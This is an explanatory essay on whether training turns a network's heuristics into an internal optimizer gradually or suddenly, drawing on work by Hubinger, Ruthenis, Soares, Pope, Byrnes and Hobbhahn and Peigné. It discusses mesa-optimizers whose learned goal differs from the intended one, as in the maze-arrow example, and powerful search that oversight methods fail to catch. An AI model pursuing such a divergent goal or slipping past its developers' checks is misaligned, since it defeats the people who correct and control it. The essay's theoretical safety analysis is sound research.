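# Whether gradient descent turns heuristics into an optimizer gradually or by a sudden transition

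## Heuristics, search and learned optimizers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Programmers choose a task and a loss, which is a number that measures the network's error on the task. They then run a training procedure, usually gradient descent, that changes the weights until the loss is low. Gradient descent constrains what the finished network achieves much more than how it does so. The network may end up with thousands of heuristics, which are learned rules of thumb that each map some feature of a situation directly to a response. Or it may end up as a learned optimizer, which is a trained network that searches by generating candidate answers or plans, scoring them against an objective and outputting the best one.

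Some researchers expect training to turn heuristics into search gradually, some expect it to happen suddenly, and others expect networks to remain collections of heuristics however large they grow. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people using "optimizer" and "sudden" to mean different things.

### One maze, several ways through

Take a network that receives a drawing of a maze and must output a route from the entrance to the exit. Its weights start out random, and so do its routes. Training software runs the network on a batch of mazes, computes the loss $L$, and works out the slope of the loss for every weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. It then moves all the weights a small distance downhill:

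$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. Training then repeats the update on the next batch. The formula has no terms for mazes, rules or plans. Training can produce any algorithm that the weights can express, provided that a series of small, mostly downhill steps leads to it.

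If every training example is the same maze, the network can store the list of turns that leads to the exit, such as left, left, right, and so on. The stored turns are quick to use but useless in any other maze, and a longer maze needs a longer list.

A general rule works better when there are many different mazes. The best-known one is to keep one hand on the wall. It requires no map or memory, and it always leads from the entrance to the exit if all the walls connect to the outer wall. It can fail when the goal is in the interior and passages loop around it, because the walker may return to the entrance without ever touching the walls near the goal. However well the rule works, it is a heuristic, because the walker never compares one corridor with another at a junction.

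Breadth-first search compares routes through a maze. It marks every cell one step from the entrance, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit, then traces the route backwards. This finds a shortest route whether or not the maze has loops, but the search may visit nearly the whole maze before it yields a first move.

If the loss depends only on whether a route reaches the exit, the hand rule (keeping one hand on the wall) and breadth-first search both score perfectly on mazes without loops. An observer could not tell from the loss curve which one the network had learned.

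### The definition of 2019

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "that is explicitly represented within the system". It is therefore not enough that an observer could describe the system as pursuing an objective. Breadth-first search in a maze qualifies, with partial routes as its candidates and distance as its score. The hand rule, which follows a wall without comparing routes, does not qualify even in a maze where it always succeeds.

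The paper illustrates this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no optimization algorithm. A human designer did the searching, among possible shapes for a cap. Daniel Filan had published the example a year earlier in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where he gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan was arguing against a definition based on effects, under which a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would without the system. He conceded that the cap is a slightly weak counterexample, because one could exclude it for being so easy to describe as a rigid object. His other example, his own liver, is harder to exclude because a liver is complicated. He would earn nothing without it, so his bank balance depends heavily on it, but nobody would conclude that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

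*The ground of optimization* proposes a rival definition, meant to resolve Filan's cases, in which a closed physical system is an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a small set of target states despite disturbances. This definition may be better for many purposes, but it doesn't distinguish heuristics from search well. A wall-follower placed anywhere in a maze without loops will still reach the exit, so the walker and the maze together seem to qualify as an optimizing system.

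Hubinger defended the internal definition in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. He argued that behaviour during training cannot distinguish a network that searches from one whose heuristics give the same results, yet the two may act very differently in a situation that training did not cover. In the maze example, such a situation would arise if the goal were moved into the interior and surrounded with loops. His example was OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. The agents appear to be trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that they were mostly "a grab bag of heuristics" and did little search. He could only guess because nobody had the tools to check.

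Current models also show that a pattern of failures can reveal something about a model's method that its score does not. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports tests in which models had to find the shortest path through a maze shown in an image. GPT-5.5 scored 96% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79%. A person traces such a path by eye in seconds. The models reach their answers in a qualitatively different way, and they give up when a path is too long to enumerate within their limit on generated text.

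Looking inside a network can also mislead. In the interview, Filan describes a maze program by a bad programmer, in which the variable "my_utility" holds a function for the longest path and "my_maximizer" holds a procedure that minimizes. The program finds shortest paths, but someone who read only the variable names would get its objective backwards. A researcher could make the same mistake after finding a suggestive pattern inside a network without working out what the network does with it.

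### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Gradient descent is itself an optimizer under the 2019 definition, since it searches over settings of the weights and its objective is the loss. If it produces a network that also searches, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the trained network the mesa-optimizer, using "mesa", in the sense of "below", as the opposite of "meta". They apply the term to the network itself, considered as something that runs an optimization process, and warn against picturing a smaller agent inside it. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is the criterion the network's own search uses to choose, and the two may differ.

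The dispute is about search that gradient descent produces in a network's weights without engineers programming it. The strongest chess and Go programs at the time of the paper are a separate case. They combined a hand-written tree search, which explores moves and replies to them, with learned heuristics that guide it, so nobody doubts that they search.

Gradient descent might produce an optimizer because a general path-finding procedure takes less space to describe than every turn of a long maze. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a training process that favours short descriptions might therefore find a network able to solve all mazes after training on just one. They also sketch a toy model in which more varied tasks favour search. Pressure for quick answers, however, favours heuristics worked out in advance. Hubinger explained on AXRP that a lookup table is enormous but fast, while an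 optimizer is compact but slow because it has to generate options before choosing one. Some tasks also don't need search; simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that most networks of the day, which took vastly more computation to train than to run, probably consisted "of highly-tuned heuristics".

### The grandmaster with one second

The paper concedes that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the mechanistic definition he was asking for.

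A grandmaster with one second to move probably plays the first move that comes to mind, without working through a tree of moves and replies. The rules of thumb behind that move come from years of play, much of it spent calculating explicitly, and they approximate what a search would find. But she isn't searching during that second, so by the 2019 definition she isn't optimizing. With ten minutes, she clearly is. With ten seconds, she might look at two candidate moves, discard the rest by feel, and skip five moves ahead in a pattern she recognizes. It is hard to say how many candidates she must consider before this counts as search, and some researchers conclude that networks have no cut-off either, only a growing stock of partial search procedures.

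*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimization, which computes a new solution for each case, from amortized optimization, which learns a mapping from problems to solutions and then applies it. Amortized optimization can take a lot of computation during learning, but each later answer takes little, as with the grandmaster's one-second move. Many systems mix the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used learned guesses to decide which moves its tree search should consider and to evaluate positions without playing them out. A commentary on the essay, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, describes the two as ends of a spectrum, with humans somewhere between them. Hubinger takes a similar view of people. When Filan asked whether he was still a mesa-optimizer while acting on autopilot, Hubinger replied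 that a person may run on heuristics most of the time and occasionally revise them by careful planning, which makes humans real but "relatively non-central" examples.

The definition can also be read too broadly. Attention layers in language models weigh many pieces of the input against one another and pass on mostly the heavily weighted ones. This could loosely be called a search with a score, which would mean that nearly every modern language model has been an optimizer all along.

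The distinction still matters because the hand rule and breadth-first search are different algorithms. If an experimenter finds a network computing routes that it then discards, the network is doing something the hand rule never does. But whether search "appeared" at some moment in training depends on how much search the speaker requires.

### What might change suddenly

Imagine that researchers save a copy of the maze network every thousand training steps (each copy is a checkpoint) and can read its insides perfectly. They could then plot four curves:

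- whether the network contains a mechanism that generates and compares routes;
- the share of its moves that this mechanism determines, as against the hand rule;
- what the network can do, for instance how large a maze it can solve;
- the loss.

People who argue about a "jump" often have different curves in mind, and one curve can jump while another changes gradually. A search mechanism might form quickly while its share of the moves grows slowly, because older heuristics still settle most of them for a long time. Or the search might deepen by one cell at a time. A test made up entirely of mazes whose exits lie more than twenty cells away could then show no success for most of the run and success soon after the depth passes twenty, even though the mechanism changed gradually. If the hand rule fails in only two mazes out of every hundred, even an instant and complete switch to search can remove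 at most those two failures, so the average loss will barely change. The loss can also fall steeply when the network learns a better heuristic and no search at all.

Whether a transition counts as sudden depends on the timescale. Gradient descent changes weights by small amounts, so nothing in the network changes instantly. A transition that takes a thousand steps looks vertical on a plot of a million-step run but gradual to someone who inspects every step. A useful definition of "sudden" is something like fast compared with the rest of training, or fast enough to fall between two checkpoints.

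A jump during training also differs from a jump across model sizes. Researchers look for the first by comparing checkpoints from one run, and for the second by comparing finished networks of different sizes. Either can occur without the other. For example, small networks might never learn to search, while a larger one learns to do so slowly over its whole run. The finished networks would then show a sharp break between sizes, although no single run contained one. Conversely, networks of every size might switch abruptly to search at some point in training, yet end up with a depth of search that grows smoothly with size. Frequent checkpoints would help a developer only with an abrupt switch within a run. Any warning of a break between sizes would have to come from smaller models, which would not have learned to search.

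How the transition happens affects whether researchers will have weak learned optimizers to study before strong ones exist. In another of Hubinger's examples on AXRP, a network is trained on small mazes with a green arrow at every exit, then tested on larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. A network that has become good at mazes might head for the exit or for the arrow, and its behaviour in training is the same in both cases. If search develops gradually, such mismatches between learned and intended goals should appear first in networks too weak to do much harm. Experimenters could study them there, though search in a small network may be too unlike search in a large one for the lessons to carry over. If instead general intelligence is a binary property "with nothing in-between", as *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* claims, researchers would have no weak version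 to study before the transition.

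## The case that a network crosses a threshold

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues at length for a threshold. Its author, Thane Ruthenis, writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong. He uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to work out how to act in any environment, including one for which the system has learned nothing suitable. He also describes it as a "heuristics generator", a component that quickly finds good rules for an unfamiliar environment without much trial and error.

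A maze network that has only the hand rule will keep following the wall in a maze with loops, however often it returns to the entrance. A network with a heuristics generator could detect that it has passed the same junction twice and start marking the corridors it has used. It might still follow the wall in ordinary mazes, but only after determining that the rule suits them.

Ruthenis argues that such a component needs an objective every time it runs, because a rule can only be good for some purpose, but that the objective can be anything. General intelligence in his account therefore includes the ability to build models of the world and a general-purpose search that uses them. This search is a single procedure that accepts many different goals and returns a plan for each.

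### Universality as an all-or-nothing property

Ruthenis begins with two analogies from mathematics. The first is Turing-completeness, the ability of a system to carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. A pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies lacks this ability, but a very simple programming language can have it. Ruthenis concludes that an important capability can be simply present or absent. The second analogy is probability theory. Only the ordinary rules of probability meet a certain short list of requirements for consistent reasoning under uncertainty, and Ruthenis concludes from this that there may be only one way to implement a capability.

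He then applies both ideas to minds. He argues that people can model any mathematical object because they can group parts into a whole and reason about the whole by different rules. For example, they can treat a series of chess moves as a strategy and a mass of traders as a market. Working memory limits how much a person can handle at once, but pen and paper extend it, so he treats this as a quantitative limit.

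He thinks any capable agent would need the same ability. An agent is part of the world and too small to hold all of it in its mind, so it has to reason with summaries. It cannot know in advance what kind of object the next summary will describe, and if it could model only some kinds, it would be stuck when it met another. If one ability works in every environment and no partial version is enough, a system either has that ability or lacks it.

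Ruthenis places language models below the threshold, even though they look versatile. If a prompt sets a made-up variable, "vulpnftj", to −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj, a language model answers 2, although that variable almost certainly never appeared in its training data. He explains this with a stored arithmetic module that has empty slots for names and values. More abstract modules have slots for whole equations, and modules above those have slots for kinds of mathematics. The network can combine and fill these modules in an enormous number of ways, but it cannot create a new one, because only gradient descent creates modules, and it does so during training.

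The analogy with Turing-completeness supports only part of this case. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours, meets it. If general intelligence is similar, the recurrent networks of 1995 may have had it, and all the progress since then would have happened above the threshold, where it can be gradual. Ruthenis replied that in a world without true generality he would expect animal minds to be more varied and harder for people to understand. Octopuses in such a world, for example, might succeed through plans that no human could follow. His reply offers some evidence that humans have a general ability, but it doesn't show that the bar is high or that training would carry a network over it quickly.

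A system can also be Turing-complete and still need too much time or memory to be useful. Ruthenis makes this point himself when he argues that larger language models will not become general, quoting a remark that some algorithms are universal in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe. The remark counts equally against his analogy, because a system can become universal without any change that a user would notice. For example, a maze search with no depth limit is universal in a way that a search capped at a thousand cells is not, but the two perform identically in every maze with fewer than a thousand cells.

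Probability theory better supports the idea that capable systems will resemble one another. But reasoners can follow its rules more or less closely. A forecaster who gives rain a 61% chance and no rain a 40% chance breaks the rules, but her forecasts are nearly as useful as if the two chances added up to 100%. The existence of a single standard therefore doesn't show whether a learner comes to meet it gradually or suddenly.

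### Why training might favour general-purpose search

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, makes a more concrete argument about search rather than intelligence as a whole. He defines general-purpose search by its input, a problem or goal from a broad range, and its output, a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. He thinks many people doubt that networks will learn it because they imagine a very inefficient version, which generates complete plans and discards the bad ones.

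People rarely plan like that. Someone planning a grocery trip may first look for a free hour and ignore everything else. She then picks a shop near where she will be at that time, and only afterwards thinks about getting the frozen food home. Each step rules out many plans without her considering them one by one.

Wentworth calls the first step problem relaxation. The planner drops most of the constraints, solves the easier problem, uses the answer to narrow the options, and puts the constraints back. In a maze on a square grid, the planner could ignore the walls. The distance from any cell to the exit is then the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. Restoring the walls can make a route longer but never shorter, so this distance is a lower limit on the true one.

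A standard algorithm called A* uses such limits to decide where to look next. It gives each cell it has reached a score,

$$f = g + h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and $h$ is the distance from there to the exit with the walls removed. It always continues from the cell with the lowest score. Suppose that one corridor has taken 6 steps to reach a cell 4 away from the exit, and another has taken 5 steps to reach a cell 9 away. Their scores are 10 and 14, so A* extends the first. If that corridor turns out to reach the exit in 12 steps, the algorithm can ignore the second, because no route through it can be shorter than 14. Breadth-first search would have gone on exploring both.

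This heuristic comes from deleting a constraint, so no programmer has to supply it separately for each maze. A system that could delete constraints from any problem would have a general source of heuristics, so at least one kind of heuristics generator is well understood. Wentworth adds that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone who is always short of time does well to find a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. A search procedure can therefore keep many of its heuristics when its goal changes.

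He expects training to find such a procedure because training favours compact solutions. A solution that needs few of a network's weights leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to reach one of them. If the training problems are varied, one general procedure needs fewer weights than many specialised ones.

Search also works by splitting a problem into smaller ones. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a search procedure can first look for a route to Sacramento. If it accepts any start and destination, it can solve this smaller problem by running itself again. A procedure that could only find routes to Seattle would need a second procedure for Sacramento. Wentworth therefore expects training to favour search that accepts new goals over search with a single built-in goal.

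One critic questioned the premise that training favours compact solutions. If it does, engineers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3 by a factor of ten or more, but its performance drops badly after a factor of about two. Someone else replied that a solution that leaves even half the directions in weight space free still occupies a very large region of that space. Those free directions may also be combinations of many weights, so engineers cannot simply delete them. The critic still became more inclined to expect A*-like algorithms inside networks. He thought the argument from recursion was stronger for networks with loops than for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, which pass information through a fixed number of layers. Others object that search needs more computation than a network has available.

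Wentworth's argument is about which algorithm training ends with and doesn't settle how fast training gets there. A search that can run itself on only a few kinds of subproblem might already be useful, and gradient descent could extend it to other kinds one at a time. The case for a threshold also needs Ruthenis's claim that generality has no intermediate forms.

### A search component that controls almost nothing

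Ruthenis separates a mechanistic jump, when the network's general component comes together, from a capability jump, when the network's behaviour shows what the component can do. He therefore does not claim that a network would become powerful as soon as the component formed. Of the four curves one might plot for the maze network, the one for the presence of a search mechanism would rise first, and the one for the share of moves it determines would rise later.

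He gives several reasons for the delay. The component may have little computation available, or the network may rarely use it. Older heuristics may override it, as instinct sometimes overrides a person's considered decision. The rest of the network may also be bad at directing it, since using general reasoning well takes some skill. He compares this to human history, in which people with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilizations.

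If the hand rule still decides 99 of every 100 moves in a maze network and a new general search decides the other one, researchers who want to change the network's behavior will get nearly all their results by working on the hand rule. Work on the search will look like a waste of effort. Their methods will fail when search takes over, and Ruthenis expects that by then the system will probably be considerably smarter than people.

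The delay might also be too short to use. Ruthenis suspects that large models already have much more computation and training than a minimal general intelligence would need. If developers found a way to reward generality even slightly, the component might go from forming to dominating within a few steps of a single training run. He considers stopping training as soon as the component appears, but developers would have to pause and inspect the network very often, using interpretability tools that did not exist when he wrote.

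Ordinary tests also wouldn't settle whether the component was there. A model that plays a newly invented game well may only be blending strategies from similar games it has learned. Inventing a new field of science would be convincing evidence, but Ruthenis thinks a system that could do that would already be too dangerous to test.

Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that a weak beginning is the optimistic scenario. He guesses that the component would be fairly powerful from the start, perhaps because it would grow out of an advanced planning module that already had plenty of resources. But a module that compares plans is already searching, so under the 2019 definition such a network would have been an optimizer before it became general. Ruthenis's threshold may therefore lie between narrow and general search, and the earlier change from heuristics to narrow search could have been gradual.

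Ruthenis's comparison with grokking raises a similar difficulty. In grokking, a network's performance on unseen examples rises rapidly, long after it has fitted its training examples. Ruthenis describes gradient descent as building some machinery gradually until the finished parts "snap together". On that account, only the last stage is sudden, and a researcher who could read the network's internals would see the parts accumulate beforehand. He would also need to explain why gradient descent would build the early parts before they work together.

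### Soares and the evidence from human evolution

Ruthenis attributes the general outlook of his essay to Wentworth and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says that he does not speak for them and that they disagree with some of his framing.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system begins to work well in domains far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He is mainly concerned that the system's good behaviour will not carry over to these domains. He says recursive self-improvement could bring about the turn but is not necessary for it.

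Soares explains the leap in ability by saying that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, and that a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. He compares this to an "attractor well", a hollow into which learners slide from many starting points. Unlike having Ruthenis's binary property, falling into a well is a matter of degree. Soares remarks that humans surpass chimpanzees at a vast range of skills without having fallen very far into it. He predicts a dramatic change in what systems can do, but his account doesn't require an all-or-nothing change in how they work. He also doesn't say that the change consists of search replacing heuristics.

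Soares's evidence is the one known case of general intelligence developing. Natural selection improved animals step by step, without foresight, and eventually produced humans. With their machines, humans travel faster and higher and carry more cargo than any other animal, so a graph of any of these quantities across the animal kingdom bends sharply when humans appear. If blind selection produced general intelligence, a process that pushes AI systems hard enough should produce it too.

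Quintin Pope, also an alignment researcher, replies that the human jump had a cause peculiar to evolution. In most species, whatever an animal learns during its life dies with it, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope assumes conservatively that a brain makes two learning updates per second. Over a generation of twenty years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, compared with a single update to the genes. Culture then allowed people to pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth survived, the gain in speed would be

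$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^9}{10^4} = 1.2 \times 10^5,$$

or roughly 100,000 times the pace of biological evolution.

AI developers put most of their computation into one long training run, and the weights retain what the model learns. They don't run billions of learning steps inside a model and then erase the result before making one small change to its design. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses several times the computation of the last one, so recovering the old computation would add relatively little. Pope concludes that nothing comparable to the arrival of culture lies ahead for AI. He accepts that AI progress could still become very fast, for example if AI systems did AI research, but he considers this a different mechanism that people should assess on its own evidence.

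Pope's account reverses Ruthenis's order of events. In Pope's version, human capabilities leapt although brains had been improving smoothly, so the leap didn't require a sudden change in the brain's underlying algorithm. The long hunter-gatherer period fits this account at least as well as it fits Ruthenis's theory. If brains had reached their modern size long before the surge in capabilities, its timing must be explained by something other than a new brain mechanism, and accumulated culture is an obvious candidate.

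Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the dispute in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* and reached a mostly pessimistic conclusion. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead compares the human genome to the code for a learning program, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. But he thinks Pope considers only how people generate and pass on ideas, and neglects how they select the good ones and keep building on them.

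Byrnes's example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data or checked their proofs by computer. They can sense which ideas are coherent, and that sense improves with practice. On a larger scale, people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with basically the same brains. Pope had argued that a system can improve itself this way only where it is better at judging its outputs than at producing them. Byrnes agrees that this is part of the explanation, but stresses that judgment can itself improve without an outside source of correct answers.

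Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the arrival of AI that can learn in this open-ended way. It might come from a new algorithm or a modest change to the training setup, and he guesses that it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. This is a break between training methods, and it could happen even if every network developed smoothly throughout its training. It therefore gives little support to the idea that gradient descent suddenly turns heuristics into search.

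### What its defenders expect from reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, by rewarding correct answers, to write long chains of intermediate steps before they respond. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that these models were not the beginning of the change he describes, even though they try out approaches and abandon some of them. He predicted that this training would make models reliable at certain fixed tasks but would not generalize much beyond domains where answers are easy to check.

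He described a language model's abilities as a scatter of points, each covering a problem solved in the training data and the problems closest to it. A model that can do one task often cannot do a very similar one, whereas a person usually can. He also argued that if language models contained even a "seed" of generality, the simple programs that ran them in a loop in early 2023 would have brought it out, but those early agents failed. This argument is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he wrote that a new general component might be weak, seldom used and very hard to detect from outside.

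Ruthenis did not expect longer chains of reasoning to solve mathematics, but said that if they did, the rest of his predictions might fail. A high score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would not be enough, because he mostly expected models to beat that test by the end of 2025 and did not consider it especially difficult. Many answers in mathematics are also easy to check, so success there would be weaker evidence about his prediction for other fields.

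Byrnes was more cautious about reasoning models in his review. He noted that training on problems with known answers had made them better at new problems in science and mathematics, though he had heard that they became slightly worse at poetry. He claimed only that the models then available to the public could not retain what they had worked out beyond their context window, as a person does when permanently revising a belief. He allowed that unreleased models might already be starting to do so.

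Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that language models are a different class of system from general intelligences and would stay so even at a thousand times the scale. In *A Bear Case*, he expects someone to cross the threshold with another approach, probably in the 2030s, though that approach might be only a slight change to the architecture. This makes his position hard to test. If he is right, smooth progress in every language model trained so far would be no evidence against a threshold, because none of them would have come near it, and a sudden change inside one of them would not be the transition he has in mind.

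One commenter on the 2023 essay complicated the argument by suggesting that a model might do little planning in a forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) and still plan well by writing down its reasoning and reading it back. He gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research and development this way without being able to plan in a single pass. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher, because even a very simple text predictor becomes Turing-complete if it learns to write out enough intermediate steps.

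## The case that optimization increases by degrees

Researchers who doubt there is a threshold often begin with how networks are built. Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argue that people who look for an "optimization module" inside a network will probably find a messy stack of heuristics that includes pieces of search instead. A network could then contain a little optimization or a lot, with no point at which it went from absent to complete.

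A maze network of this kind might have one rule that discards corridors with a visible dead end, and another that recognizes a common pattern of walls and jumps straight to its far side. It might then compare the two remaining corridors by their distance from the exit. The network compares candidates only at the end, and the earlier rules will sometimes have discarded the right corridor. If training improves the rule for dead ends, or lets the network compare three corridors instead of two, the network searches slightly better.

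Hobbhahn and Peigné call an algorithm "clean" if a programmer could easily write it in Python, or if it applies the same simple step over and over. Examples include breadth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to look ahead. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly extends a promising line of play, estimates who is winning and updates its assessment of the moves that led there. Hobbhahn and Peigné originally expected a mesa-optimizer to run a clean algorithm like these. They now expect it to resemble the grandmaster with one second to move, who uses rules of thumb that approximate a search instead of running one.

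Some of the mess comes from reducing the computation that search takes. *Searching for Search*, an earlier post that Hobbhahn and Peigné build on, points out that chess players shrink the problem before they explore it. They may consider only positions that deal with a threat to the queen, or think about patterns of pieces instead of each piece separately. Hobbhahn and Peigné add the shortcuts that the grandmaster takes with ten seconds to move. A researcher looking for a tree of moves in such a player's head would find most of its branches missing.

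### What a fixed number of layers allows

A feed-forward network can't rerun the same step the way a computer program reruns a loop, because it passes information through its layers once, in order, and each layer has its own weights. It needs a copy of the step in every layer that performs it. Ten rounds of breadth-first search would take about ten copies and would reach only the cells within ten steps of a maze's entrance. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that this is a very inefficient use of space.

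A network with $n$ layers that used each layer for one round of tree search would get only $n$ rounds, and Hobbhahn and Peigné think it would probably do worse than a network that relied on heuristics. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition, and this lets one layer do many things at once. Hobbhahn and Peigné expect networks to use this capacity for compressed heuristics that cover several steps of a search together, even if those heuristics fail in unusual cases. Most tasks also don't require open-ended search.

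The same architecture does let a network do some search. In a transformer, every layer reads from a running record, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Attention can narrow many options to a few, the calculations that follow can work on those few, and a later layer can evaluate the results. Hobbhahn and Peigné therefore think transformers already do mesa-optimization, but not well enough for meaningful long-term planning. They also cite AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, whose network still plays very well with its tree search switched off. They accept that this doesn't show that the network searches internally, since its heuristics may only approximate what a search would find.

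All of this is more about what a finished network looks like than how training produced it. Hobbhahn and Peigné write that GPT-2 does a bit of mesa-optimization, GPT-3 a bit more and GPT-4 still more. That trend is across models, so it doesn't show what happens within a training run. Progress within a run would be gradual overall if search were made of many small pieces, but a limit on the number of layers doesn't guarantee that it is.

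The limit on repetition also loosens when a model writes out its reasoning and reads it back, because the same weights then run again for each new piece of text. Hobbhahn and Peigné say they would need to rethink their arguments if architectures became more recurrent, reusing the same components in a loop. They also care less about whether a network "truly" optimizes than about whether it can make long-term plans that would cause serious harm.

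They place such abilities on a spectrum. The lower part includes language models that reason step by step over a long text, and the middle includes models that also store their plans in an external memory and act on them later. The top is an imagined system that simulates large parts of the world, such as the reactions of many people to a political event, and picks the action whose simulated outcome scores best. Reasoning models and agents that keep notes have since made the lower and middle parts familiar. These systems have a loop, so the need to copy a step into many layers no longer explains why their search should stay partial.

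### The knapsack test

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes predictions that experiments could refute. One concerns the knapsack problem, in which the solver has to choose the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and there are two kinds of item, each in unlimited supply. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 9, and item B weighs 5 kg and is worth 7. A simple heuristic is to first take the item with the most value per kilogram. That is A, but nothing else fits after one A, so the total is 9, while two Bs would have been worth 14.

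A method called dynamic programming always finds the best answer. It works out the best value for a limit of 1 kg, then 2 kg and so on, using the earlier answers each time:

$$V(c) = \max\bigl(V(c-1),\; 9 + V(c-6),\; 7 + V(c-5)\bigr)$$

Here $V(c)$ is the best value that fits into $c$ kilograms, and $V(0)$ is zero. The method skips any option that would need a negative limit. When it reaches 10 kg, it already has $V(9) = 9$, $V(4) = 0$ and $V(5) = 7$. It compares 9, 9 + 0 and 7 + 7, and picks 14.

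The method is clean because it applies one rule ten times. Hobbhahn and Peigné predict that a network trained on small knapsack problems will not rediscover this method or the standard recursive solution. They expect it to learn heuristics that share some aspects of these procedures but otherwise differ, and they predict the same for networks trained on mazes or chess.

They also predict that a general-purpose language model such as GPT-3 chooses most of its chess moves using refined heuristics and does not call an internal optimizer. It should therefore use different circuits (groups of weights that work together on a task) for chess and Go, although a single tree search could handle both. They suggest giving a model symmetrical versions of the same situation and checking where its internal computations diverge.

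One commenter found a tension in their reasoning. If superposition lets a layer do so much at once, the network may have room for a copy of the search step in every layer, and the copies would be useful if a general search lowered the loss on many tasks. The reply suggested, with little confidence, that a layer might still do better with something other than a copy. The commenter also thought the outcome would depend on the size of the problem. A network with more layers than the maximum weight should learn dynamic programming, and a shallower one might learn an approximation to it. The reply said that finding dynamic programming in a trained network would be a reason to change one's view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

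The objection is a good one because it starts from a premise that Hobbhahn and Peigné accept. But even if copies are easy to add, the transition needn't be sudden. In the example, a network with five copies of the rule could solve every problem with a limit of up to 5 kg, and each further copy would raise that limit by 1 kg. The network would be running a clean algorithm that had grown gradually. Evidence of clean search inside a network would therefore count against the prediction of messy heuristics, but not against gradual growth.

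### Smooth trends under a binary property

In the discussion under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, one critic agreed with Ruthenis that universality is binary, but expected it to arrive when fairly smooth trends, such as the complexity and generality of the learned heuristics, pass some level. For example, if a maze network's search gets one cell deeper with each stretch of training, the network will eventually be able to solve every maze on a twenty-by-twenty grid. It either can or can't solve them all, but the stretch of training that gets it there deepens the search by one cell, the same as the stretch before.

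The critic therefore expected no jump in capability at the crossing, and thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal. The critic thought the other two features that Ruthenis attributes to general intelligence, adapting actively to new situations and pursuing goals, would probably also increase continuously. The critic also did not expect the problems of controlling AI to change much in kind after the crossing, so developers could learn to handle them on weaker systems.

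Ruthenis replied that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Before that point, its heuristics need correction from outside, through trial and error or a training signal. Afterwards, it can construct an abstract idea, reason with it and build another on top, without first testing each one against the world. He expects such chains of reasoning to become the system's main way of thinking and to change its internal workings.

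The critic accepted that the ability to build such chains could start a new feedback loop, but saw no reason why it would be much more powerful than existing ones, such as AI research producing better AI, which helps human researchers do more AI research. The critic also noted that the argument had moved from a jump in capabilities to a jump in how fast they grow, but conceded that a large enough change in speed would have many of the same consequences.

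Ruthenis's answer depends on the assumption that existing scientific data already determine many laws and technologies that nobody has worked out, so a sufficiently good thinker could find them even if all experiments stopped today. The new loop would then run at the speed of thought rather than of laboratory work. As evidence, he pointed to specialised AI systems that solve protein folding better than the best algorithms people had designed by hand. Their success suggests that data can hold answers people have missed. It is weaker evidence that universality plays a special role, since Ruthenis himself describes these systems as narrow, and they needed no chain of self-made abstractions.

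Another commenter thought it strange to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, and suggested the sum of a geometric series as a better analogy than an on-off switch. If a first round of ideas is worth $a$, and each round leads to another worth $r$ times as much, the total is

$$a + ar + ar^2 + \dots = \frac{a}{1-r} \qquad (0 \le r < 1).$$

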